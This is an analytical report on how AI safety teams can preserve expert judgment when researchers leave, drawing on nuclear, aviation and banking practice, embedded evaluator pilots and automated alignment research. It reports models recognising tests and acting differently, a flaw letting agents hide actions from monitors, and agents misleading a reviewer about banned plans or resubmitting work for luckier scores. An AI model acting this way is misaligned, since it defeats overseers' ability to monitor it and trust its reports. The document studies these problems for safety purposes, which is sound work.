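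A team could count how often the trained model writes that it suspects a test. If it does so in half the cases and misbehaves in hardly any of the others, the suspicion it writes down cannot explain the drop in misbehaviour. The model might still suspect a test without writing so, and the count can't measure that. The tests it recognises may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more artificial, so comparing the two groups isn't a clean experiment.

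A written protocol can settle a good deal of this, and an experienced reader adds something at each step.

| Question | What a written protocol can settle | What an experienced reader adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did covert actions become rarer? | Run the same tests on both versions and count | Notices when the automatic grader has mislabelled an honest mistake as deception |
| Does the model mention tests more often? | Count mentions under a fixed definition | Works out what unusual wording means |
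| Does the suspicion affect its behaviour? | Add or remove the suspicion and run the test again | Sees whether the edited reasoning still resembles the model's own |
| Does it recognise tests silently? | Only partial evidence, from more realistic tests | Guesses what gave a test away and designs one without it |
| Is the remaining doubt acceptable? | Compare the result with a limit set in advance | Judges whether the limit still makes sense for this model |

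One problem in the study was that o3 sometimes used words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "illusions" in ways that differ from ordinary English. If o3 used "watchers" to mean the people checking on it, a grader that searches for "test" would miss the sentence. A reader who has seen hundreds of these passages may have a good idea of what the word usually means, but could be wrong, and a new model may use it differently.

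A reader's judgment matters more when covert actions are rare. At a rate of 13%, a thousand runs produce about 130 covert actions, so the count describes the problem quite well. At 0.4% they produce about four, and it matters a lot whether those are trivial slips or careful attempts to hide something. One person can read all four in an afternoon. They should also read runs that passed, because a clean transcript is less reassuring if training has put pressure on the reasoning itself, as Baker and colleagues found.

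If the reader leaves, the successor inherits the protocol, the counts and a note that the reader discounted 12 runs because the model had recognized that a company name was invented. The note leaves out what made the reader check the name. The successor may apply the rule about company names perfectly and still miss the next giveaway, such as an email dated on a Sunday.

If the expert and successor overlapped for a few weeks, they could find out how much of the expert's judgment had been passed on. They could read the same 50 transcripts separately, record their verdicts, and discuss the differences. The disagreements would be most useful, because the expert would have to explain things that had seemed obvious. Some of the transcripts should come from models with planted flaws, because agreement alone would show only that the successor had learned to think like the expert.

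### How alignment researchers teach judgment

Researchers often call this skill "research taste". John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI for three months in 2024, wrote in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that choosing the right problems matters more than technical skill. He thought people develop this ability over time by watching which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. This learning is slow by Kahneman and Klein's standard, since an idea can take years to prosper.

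Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, proposed a faster way to develop research judgment in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The learner writes a list of research ideas and asks a mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and the two then discuss the scores that surprised the learner. This gives the learner feedback in an hour instead of the year an experiment might take. But the feedback is only the mentor's opinion, which may be wrong. If the mentor overrates a line of research, the learner will probably overrate it too, and the same mistake could spread widely in a field where a few well-known people train most newcomers.

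The best-known mentorship programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which places junior researchers with established ones. Its main phase has usually lasted about ten weeks, and some participants continue for six months or more. That is long enough to finish a small project under supervision, but probably too short to learn which projects are worth doing, since few results prove right or wrong that quickly.

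No published figure shows how long it takes to learn alignment judgment. The sapphire case suggests that this depends on what the learner already knows. Chekhov passed on his method in three working weeks spread over a year, but the Glasgow physicists were already skilled at similar measurements, and Collins noted that the two groups shared the same broad language of science. A colleague who has worked beside a departing expert may need weeks, while a graduate with no research experience may need years.

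The evidence that mentorship works is encouraging but indirect. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) covers 72 former participants, 46% of those from the programme's first four rounds, and reports that about 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. But people with good news are more likely to answer a survey, and MATS selects applicants who already want to do this work, so many would have done it anyway. Having a job in the field also isn't evidence of good judgment unless employers can recognise it.

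The shortage of mentors matters more because learners cannot manage with books alone. The fellowship programmes planned for 2026 would produce roughly two trainees for every person already working in AI safety, and most of those already in the field are not experienced enough to teach judgment. AI assistants that spread expert practice may ease the shortage. For now, a senior researcher who resigns often leaves several half-trained people behind, and evidence from science indicates that students suffer most from such losses.

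MATS or a similar programme could test its teaching more directly by asking participants to judge a set of transcripts with known answers before and after their ten weeks, and giving the same task to applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the participants improved more, mentorship would be teaching something beyond what motivated people pick up alone. The test would also show which parts of the job people can learn in ten weeks, which could help a team about to lose its most experienced reader decide what to practise first.

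## Which measures keep a capability alive when people leave?

The nuclear industry has long had to plan for losing experts, because a plant must keep running safely while a generation of its staff retires. Bank and airline regulators also have rules about which posts must be filled and what the people in them must know. David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, wanted AI companies to learn from industries like these.

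### Scoring the risk of losing someone

In the late 1990s, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, could see a wave of retirements coming. The average age in its nuclear division was approaching 47, and people retired at 55 on average. In 2002 the division introduced a process for retaining the knowledge of departing employees. By 2006, about 35% of the workforce had retired over six years, and another 35% would become eligible to retire within five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006).

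TVA's *Knowledge Retention* sets out a process for managers that gives each employee two scores from 1 to 5. The first measures how soon the person is likely to leave, and the second measures how critical and hard to fill the post is.

| Score | How soon the person may leave | How hard the post is to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This financial year or next | Critical knowledge that nobody has written down; three to five years to learn; no replacement ready |
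| 4 | Third financial year | Critical knowledge, with a few notes or a few people elsewhere who share it; two to four years to learn |
| 3 | Fourth financial year | Documents or colleagues on site hold the knowledge; one to two years to learn |
| 2 | Fifth financial year | Up-to-date procedures and training exist; less than a year to learn |
| 1 | Sixth financial year or later | Outside recruits are easy to find and need little training |

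The manager multiplies the scores. If the total is 20 or more, the post immediately needs a replacement plan with dates, and usually a period when the successor works beside the incumbent. A post that scores 16 to 19 needs a staffing plan, and one that scores 10 to 15 needs some thought about how to fill it. Below 10, the manager only has to note what the post does and whether it will need filling.

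For each important post, the manager then finds out what the person knows that others don't and what would happen if that knowledge were lost. Writing it down is one remedy. TVA also trained colleagues, changed equipment or procedures so that nobody needed the knowledge, and brought back retired staff.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, has promoted the method worldwide. In *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), it wrote that the method "has proved itself in nuclear power plants". Others have copied it. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African power company, also combines a position factor and an attrition factor into a total risk.

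The evidence behind the IAEA's claim is weaker than it sounds, because the people recommending the method helped to create or spread it. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) describes the method in a specialist journal, but its team came from TVA and the IAEA. *Succession Planning*, a review by TVA's own inspector general of the company's plans for an ageing workforce, lists knowledge retention among the programmes TVA had adopted, but that doesn't show whether it worked. TVA kept running reactors while a third of its nuclear staff retired, but it would probably have done something about the retirements anyway, so nobody can say how much the scores helped.

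### Scoring two safety posts

Ana and Dina, from the invented team of six, show how the method would work on a safety team. Ana's post scores 5 because only she can tell whether a doubtful test result is real, and someone else would need years to learn that. Dina deals with the outside testers and writes the system card with Emil, who could take over most of her work, so her post scores 3. Ana is 31 and seems settled, while Dina has told her manager that she is leaving for a university in the summer.

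| Person | How soon she may leave | How hard the post is to fill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Dina | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The manager would spend the spring preparing for Dina's departure and do nothing about Ana's. If a competitor then hires Ana in March, her total jumps from 5 to 25 on the day she resigns, leaving perhaps two weeks to act.

TVA could predict departures because most were retirements. Safety researchers are mostly far from retirement, and they leave over a launch decision or a better offer. A manager could replace TVA's first score with the chance that the person leaves within a year, and the second with the number of months before someone else could do the work. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of months without cover.

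Suppose Ana has an 18% chance of leaving, roughly the yearly rate for OpenAI recruits in SignalFire's figures, and replacing her would take 24 months. The expected loss is 4.3 months. Dina is 95% certain to leave, but Emil could cover for her after four months, so the expected loss is 3.8 months. Ana now ranks slightly ahead of Dina. The replacement times are invented, and the order would reverse if Emil needed five months. But to do the calculation, the manager has to estimate how long each replacement would take, which is more useful than asking when Ana turns 60.

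TVA can also give the same total to very different situations. Ana scores 5, and so would someone who is leaving next week from a job that anybody could do. The method scores people one at a time, so it misses the risk of a joint departure. A safety team could add a column for anything that might make several people leave together, such as a shared manager or a planned launch that they all oppose.

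A researcher who finds out that the company's list rates them likely to leave may take it as a sign of distrust, especially if the company has recently searched for leakers. A list that scores positions, and assumes the same leaving rate for everyone who hasn't announced a departure date, is easier to defend.

### Handovers, minimum crews and named managers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need when they start. Under the FCA's guidance, this should include judgment and opinion as well as facts, and a view on which issues to deal with first. The departing manager can write this up in a handover note, though the FCA accepts that it won't always be practical to ask them.

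This duty would help a new head of preparedness at OpenAI, who needs to know which test results the last one distrusted and why. Because the duty falls on the firm, it applies even when someone leaves in anger, and a sensible firm would ask its senior people to keep their notes up to date. The FCA's original rules also let a stand-in cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without approval, whereas OpenAI had no single head of preparedness for about ten months.

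The duty covers only senior managers, however. Tomek Korbak was not one, but as OpenAI's technical contact with METR he had as much to hand over as many executives. People are also likely to write cautiously in a handover note that a regulator may one day read. When UK regulators reviewed the wider regime for senior managers in 2020, most firms said that it had improved people's behaviour. But firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that, and the answer was not about handovers.

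US nuclear regulators normally require a plant with one reactor in operation to have four licensed operators on site for every shift, two of them senior. If somebody fails to turn up, the plant can typically run one operator short for up to two hours while it finds a replacement. Operators have to pass a written examination and an operating test to get a licence, and they keep taking tests afterwards. A plant therefore has to train more operators than it needs on an ordinary day, or it can't run when several are ill.

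The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its minimum crew sizes when covid spread in March 2020, but it offered plants exemptions from its limits on working hours so that they could keep their crews complete. This meant longer shifts, and a minimum crew size can wear out the people who have to meet it.

An AI company could set a minimum crew for a launch. It might require two people to read the flagged transcripts separately before release. But minimum crews work at nuclear plants because operators hold licences showing they can do the job, and nobody licenses people to recognise a deceptive model. The company would first need to test its reviewers, for example by having them find planted flaws. Otherwise the rule would ensure the number of reviewers but not their skill.

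US airlines must fill certain management positions, including director of safety and director of operations, and must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within 10 days if one changes hands or falls vacant. The rule ensures that a regulator with power over the airline knows about the gap, though it doesn't train a successor. By contrast, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of preparedness without any public announcement. US airlines have become very safe, but so many rules and technologies changed over the same decades that this rule's contribution can't be measured.

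### What AI companies and lawmakers have written down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company carries out those rules. In 2024 Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish. Both were co-founders and McCandlish stayed at Anthropic, so Kaplan could still ask him questions, which made the handover easier than most in AI safety.

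OpenAI gives similar duties to a committee, its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sends important decisions to internal governance bodies. A committee keeps its authority to decide when any one member leaves, but it does less to preserve members' skill at finding problems.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, comes closest to a staffing rule. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks appropriate resources, including staff. The code also expects the teams that evaluate models to have suitable qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate or several years' experience.

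The code leaves each company to work out how many people count as appropriate resources. Regulators using it could ask how many people can do each essential task, since it is hard to call resources appropriate if one resignation would stop the tests for biological weapons.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their "internal governance practices" for putting it into effect. A company could describe its deputies and handovers under that phrase, but it could also leave them out. SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage serious risks from retaliation if they report dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Those protections might keep some people from resigning, because they give worried employees another option.

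New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The state has since rewritten much of the act to follow California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Requiring companies to name someone is useful mainly if the regulator also learns when that person leaves. Copying the airline rule would add almost no work for a company, which would only have to report within 10 days that a safety post was vacant and who was covering it.

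Lawsuits work more slowly. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can decide whether a company neglected safety, but by then the people who could have prevented the harm may have left.

### Evaluators as a reserve outside the company

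Embedded evaluators could retain some of the expertise an AI company loses when people leave. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

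Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives its reasons). If it succeeds, some people outside Anthropic will be able to judge its models even after an important employee resigns. Anthropic wants evaluators to have four things:

- the expertise to assess the most capable models and to notice when a test has gone wrong
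- financial and operational independence from the company
- access that extends to how the company trained a model and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish what they find

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest tier and can publish without approval.

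According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), in the top tier Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories it has defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

OpenAI's first arrangement of this kind was much more restrictive. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff escorted them on site, and their work devices stayed in the building.

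In three weeks, two people who had never worked on the monitoring system found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The speed of these discoveries suggests that much of the skill transfers between organisations. But this was a single pilot, and finding faults may be easier for an outsider than taking over the system and keeping it working.

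The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. If the engineers who fixed the faults leave, OpenAI still has the full report. Other companies, and researchers who may one day work for OpenAI, have only the summary.

| Arrangement | People and time | Main limits on access | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can criticise them |
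| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One person each for three weeks | Escorted visits; some technical staff | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Facts from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | No results from models that OpenAI uses only internally |

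The last two pilots have better terms than their limits suggest. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. The full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Transluce is taking no payment. Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a fact, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the deal.

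### How much of a reserve is it?

METR's work at Anthropic has already changed some minds. By mid-November, its researchers had published a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. They had not expected a substantial acceleration.

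Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Here, someone outside the company judged how serious a finding was.

The redactions show how much of that judgment stays private. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, according to METR, some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic had also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check the most important part of the argument, so if the METR team dispersed, other researchers could not continue the analysis from the published report.

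METR's evaluators also depend on the people whose departure they might have to make up for. METR explained that its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks relied partly on interviews with key employees and on an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. If those employees left, the next review would have less information. Embedded staff can partly avoid this problem by reading the code and records themselves, which is one reason longer access is more useful than a visit.

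There are also few people who could step in. Each organisation had one researcher in the OpenAI pilot, a truck factor of one. METR has six people at Anthropic, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops METR from training replacements in advance. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, so Transluce needs its approval to replace anyone who resigns.

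Evaluators and AI companies also recruit from the same pool. Mikita Balesni's move from Apollo to OpenAI shifted expertise from an evaluator to a company without adding anyone to the field. Better-paid jobs at AI companies will tend to keep drawing people away from evaluators unless the evaluators can match the pay or offer something the companies can't.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admitted that the parallel isn't exact. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators. Experts raised this concern with Reuters, in a report carried by CNA. A company under commercial pressure could let an agreement lapse just as its own safety staff were leaving. The White House accord of September 2026, in which both companies promised to work with outside auditors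 or evaluators, is voluntary and would not prevent this.

Relying too heavily on evaluators can also weaken the company's own staff. The IAEA has published separate guidance on how nuclear operators lose knowledge when they contract work out. If Apollo ran all of OpenAI's tests for deception, OpenAI's researchers would get less practice at reading the results, and after a few years they might no longer be able to judge Apollo's work. OpenAI's agreements don't go that far, since the assessors check tests and monitors that OpenAI's own staff built.

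Outside evaluators embedded in a company could preserve knowledge of its models if its own team broke up, and the company could not reassign them as it could an internal deputy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who stay through several rounds of training would see how a model changed and which warnings people dismissed. The company could end their access, but readers of their earlier reports would notice that the reports had stopped.

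### What the measures cost

Training a second person is the most direct protection, but it also takes the most staff time. Suppose that learning a colleague's task takes a fifth of one person's time for a year and teaching it takes a tenth of another's, for a total of 3.6 person-months. At the leaving rate from the earlier calculation, having a second person who can do the task cuts the chance of losing the skill that year from 25% to 6.3%. If losing it would stop the task for 12 months, the training prevents an average of 2.25 months of stoppage.

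On those numbers, the training is worthwhile if a month without the task does more harm than losing 1.6 person-months of research. That is clearly true of a test the company needs before every launch, but doubtful for an exploratory project. Ana's team has five tasks with only one author. Covering all five would take 1.5 of the team's six person-years, and most of the work would fall on Ana, Boris and Dina, who are already the busiest.

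A manager could therefore start with the task that is hardest to relearn and would block a launch. Ana could spend a tenth of her time teaching Boris to judge doubtful results and leave the other tasks for next year. Research would slow a little, and the team would still have four tasks that depend on one person. The manager could hire instead, but somebody would have to train the recruits too.

| Measure | What it can keep | Cost | Where it fails |
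|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Nothing directly; they show where to act first | Managers' time, and perhaps staff's trust | Sudden exits and joint departures |
| A second trained person | Know-how and, with enough practice together, judgment | About 0.3 person-years per task, on invented figures | When both people leave together |
| A handover note and an overlap | Know-how and introductions to outside contacts | A few weeks of two salaries | Dismissals, and moves to a rival |
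| A minimum crew for launches | Know-how and judgment | Launches wait when someone is missing | When nobody has tested the crew's skill |
| A named post with power to delay a launch | Part of a leader's standing | Slower decisions | When the holder lacks allies or evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | Some judgment, and a memory of past tests | Staff time and the risk of leaks | When access ends |

Some of these measures depend on how a person leaves. A company that walks people out on the day it fires them can't have them overlap with a successor, so it needs a second person on every outside relationship before any dispute begins. A company can also pay a former employee to answer questions for a few months, as TVA did with its retired staff, but a researcher who has joined a competitor will seldom be free to help.

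Standing is the hardest to preserve through rules. A post can come with formal power, but that doesn't ensure that its holder will be willing to use it against a popular launch, or that colleagues will back the decision. A fixed term could help a little, because a leader who can't be quietly moved aside has less to lose by saying no. But company rules can't stop the leader from resigning.

Secrecy limits these measures because a company can only train people who are allowed to know. Anthropic withholds its model architectures from METR for fear of leaks, though Clubic reported that the company generally tries to share them after an internal review when enough is at stake. A company may have only two or three people who understand both a secret design and its effect on a model's written reasoning. Losing them may do the most harm, and security rules may prevent the company from training anyone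 else.

Security teams have good reasons for such rules. The Straits Times reported that AI companies worry evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. But engineers who know the same secrets already change employers, and some move straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the extra risk from one more trained safety researcher is probably small compared with the risk companies already accept. A company could clear two safety researchers for each secret project at the start, while the design is still easy to change, instead of looking for a second after the first resigns.

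## Can AI systems hold what departing experts know?

Training a second person takes months of two people's time, and the second person can resign too. An AI system that had learned how an expert works would still be available after the expert left, and it could help several newcomers at once. The best evidence that this can work comes from customer support, where industry estimates suggest 60% of staff leave every year.

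### How a support tool spread good practice

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

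The company introduced an assistant that ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its developer had trained it further on past chats, labeled with whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company rated that agent a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore it, and on average they followed 38% of its suggestions.

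The developer could train only a few agents at a time to use the tool, so members of the same team got it in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the tool with similar agents who didn't, adjusting for each person's usual performance and length of service.

With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not get faster overall, and both their success rate and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

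That pattern would be expected if the tool was passing the best agents' habits to everyone else, since it would only be suggesting what the best agents already did. The wording of the chats also fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' text rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among those using the tool. *Generative AI at Work* treats this as only suggestive, because the mix of customers' problems may also have changed.

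Software failures, which sometimes stopped the assistant for minutes or hours, provided a better test. During these outages, agents who had used the tool for a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster even without its suggestions. Only agents who had followed its advice closely from the start showed this gain, so they seem to have learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

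Outages were rare, though, and the estimates are noisy. The tool's apparent benefit was larger during outages than when it was working. This is hard to explain by learning alone and suggests that the chats during outages were unusual.

The tool may also have reduced turnover. Agents with less than six months' service were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave if they had the tool, compared with a usual rate of 25%. But the company may have given it first to people it expected to stay.

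*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, with less encouraging results on quality. The company's AI support assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers were no less likely to contact support again within three days. It also disrupted the work of the best agents. A company that measured only speed and ratings could easily overestimate how much expertise the tool had passed on.

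### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The most direct test in AI safety came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. Kirchner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an automated researcher.

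| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in the data it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
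| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure, starting from a survey of published research that other agents had compiled. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before any results came in. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code on a forum for up to 48 hours.

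A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The evaluator combined three to five tests for each failure, and if a method made no progress on even one of them, the total was zero.

Anthropic reported that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

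For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

But the humans had to submit an idea without trying it out, while the agents learned from each attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores for each failure, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas.

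Anthropic reported that, on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six researchers' ideas. But it also wrote that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. If both statements use the same scale, one person closed well over half the gap with an untested idea. A company worried about key-person risk should care more about that person than about the average.

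### Who measured these results?

Anthropic's researchers chose the failures and the tests, while its Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating.

The search for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might have been harder to catch.

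Anthropic's most ambitious result has the same limits. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Those scores cover only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

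Chen and colleagues seem to have become more careful in their claims. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the later paper drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They have published their code, so outsiders can repeat the work. METR, an outside group, estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but that estimate concerned progress in capabilities and is weak evidence of how much safety work AI could take over.

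### Whose expertise did the agents have?

Most of the agents' expertise was already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on one known technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used another established family of techniques. The agents combined and tuned these ideas much faster than a person could.

This is good news for succession. If a researcher publishes a method and then resigns, an agent can take up that method for $4 an hour. Starting the agents from one of the human researchers' ideas did not improve their results, which suggests that they could find a promising direction without expert guidance. But all the agents had read the same human-written literature, so the experiment can't show that human ideas are unnecessary.

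The work by Chen and colleagues also doesn't show that an agent can take over a departing colleague's unwritten knowledge, because people had already made the decisions that require the most judgment, such as which failures matter and which tests measure them properly. The researchers recommend keeping that division, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods agents find, which would make the person who chooses the tests the key person.

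Before an expert leaves, a company could compare their verdicts with the AI system's, as it would with a human successor's, to find out how much of their judgment the system has learned.

### What a safety team could teach a system

The support company had millions of recorded chats and knew how most of them had ended. A safety team has far fewer examples and often never learns the outcome. Suppose Ana, from the invented team of six, reviews ten doubtful test results a week. After a year, a system could learn from about 500 of her verdicts, but for most of them the only evidence that she was right would be her own opinion.

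A system trained on the verdicts of a departing expert, Ana, would learn to agree with her. If she tended to dismiss a certain kind of warning, the system would go on dismissing it after she left, and a newcomer would have less reason to question a tool that had always matched her judgment.

The support company's product was also fairly stable, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that in a fast-changing setting a tool could spread outdated practice. They found that the best agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If these agents stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have fewer good examples to learn from. In a safety team, the supply of new examples stops when the expert leaves, while the models under test keep changing.

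The case for collecting the examples is still strong. The support company didn't have to ask its best agents to explain their methods, because their chats were already on file. A safety team could likewise save each reviewer's verdicts and comments as the reviewer works. The team would then have a record even if the reviewer left in anger or the company dismissed them without a handover. Some reviewers may not want to train their own replacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward top performers for the examples they provide.

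### When two people check the work of hundreds of agents

Chen and colleagues summarise a 2026 paper in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks where people can't judge the results well, because mistakes go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing tests partly for this reason. They accept that agents have no target when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test.

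Even where tests exist, the time needed for review is a problem. Spending half an hour on each of the study's 1,601 methods would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Chen and colleagues therefore had the agents write short papers and used another model for the first round of checking.

Automation can also concentrate key-person risk. Suppose six people each do a sixth of a team's safety work and check it themselves. If one leaves, the team loses about 17% of its checking capacity. Now suppose agents do most of the research, the team produces ten times as much, and two people check the results. If one of them leaves, the team loses half its checking capacity, and the other has to check twice as much or let some of it through unread. The team may be far more productive than before, so its managers could miss how fragile it has become.

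Automated work can give a successor a much fuller account than the notes most people leave behind. The agents in Anthropic's study left a written description of every method, the exact code and a record of their reasoning. That account would not include the previous reviewer's reasons for trusting some results and doubting others.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this, because copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. If three copies of Opus 4.8 all miss the same kind of deception, they provide little more protection than one, much as a backup expert doesn't help if both experts leave together. A company could use models from different developers, but their training may overlap, and some developers will not want to show unreleased models to a competitor's system.

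### Does relying on AI weaken people's skill?

Someone on the team has to stay skilled enough to notice when the AI system is wrong. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people learn a new skill with an AI assistant. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

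The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with AI was about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The biggest gap in scores was in debugging (finding out why code fails). Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug.

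How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four participants who left all the coding to it scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious. The experiment also took about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

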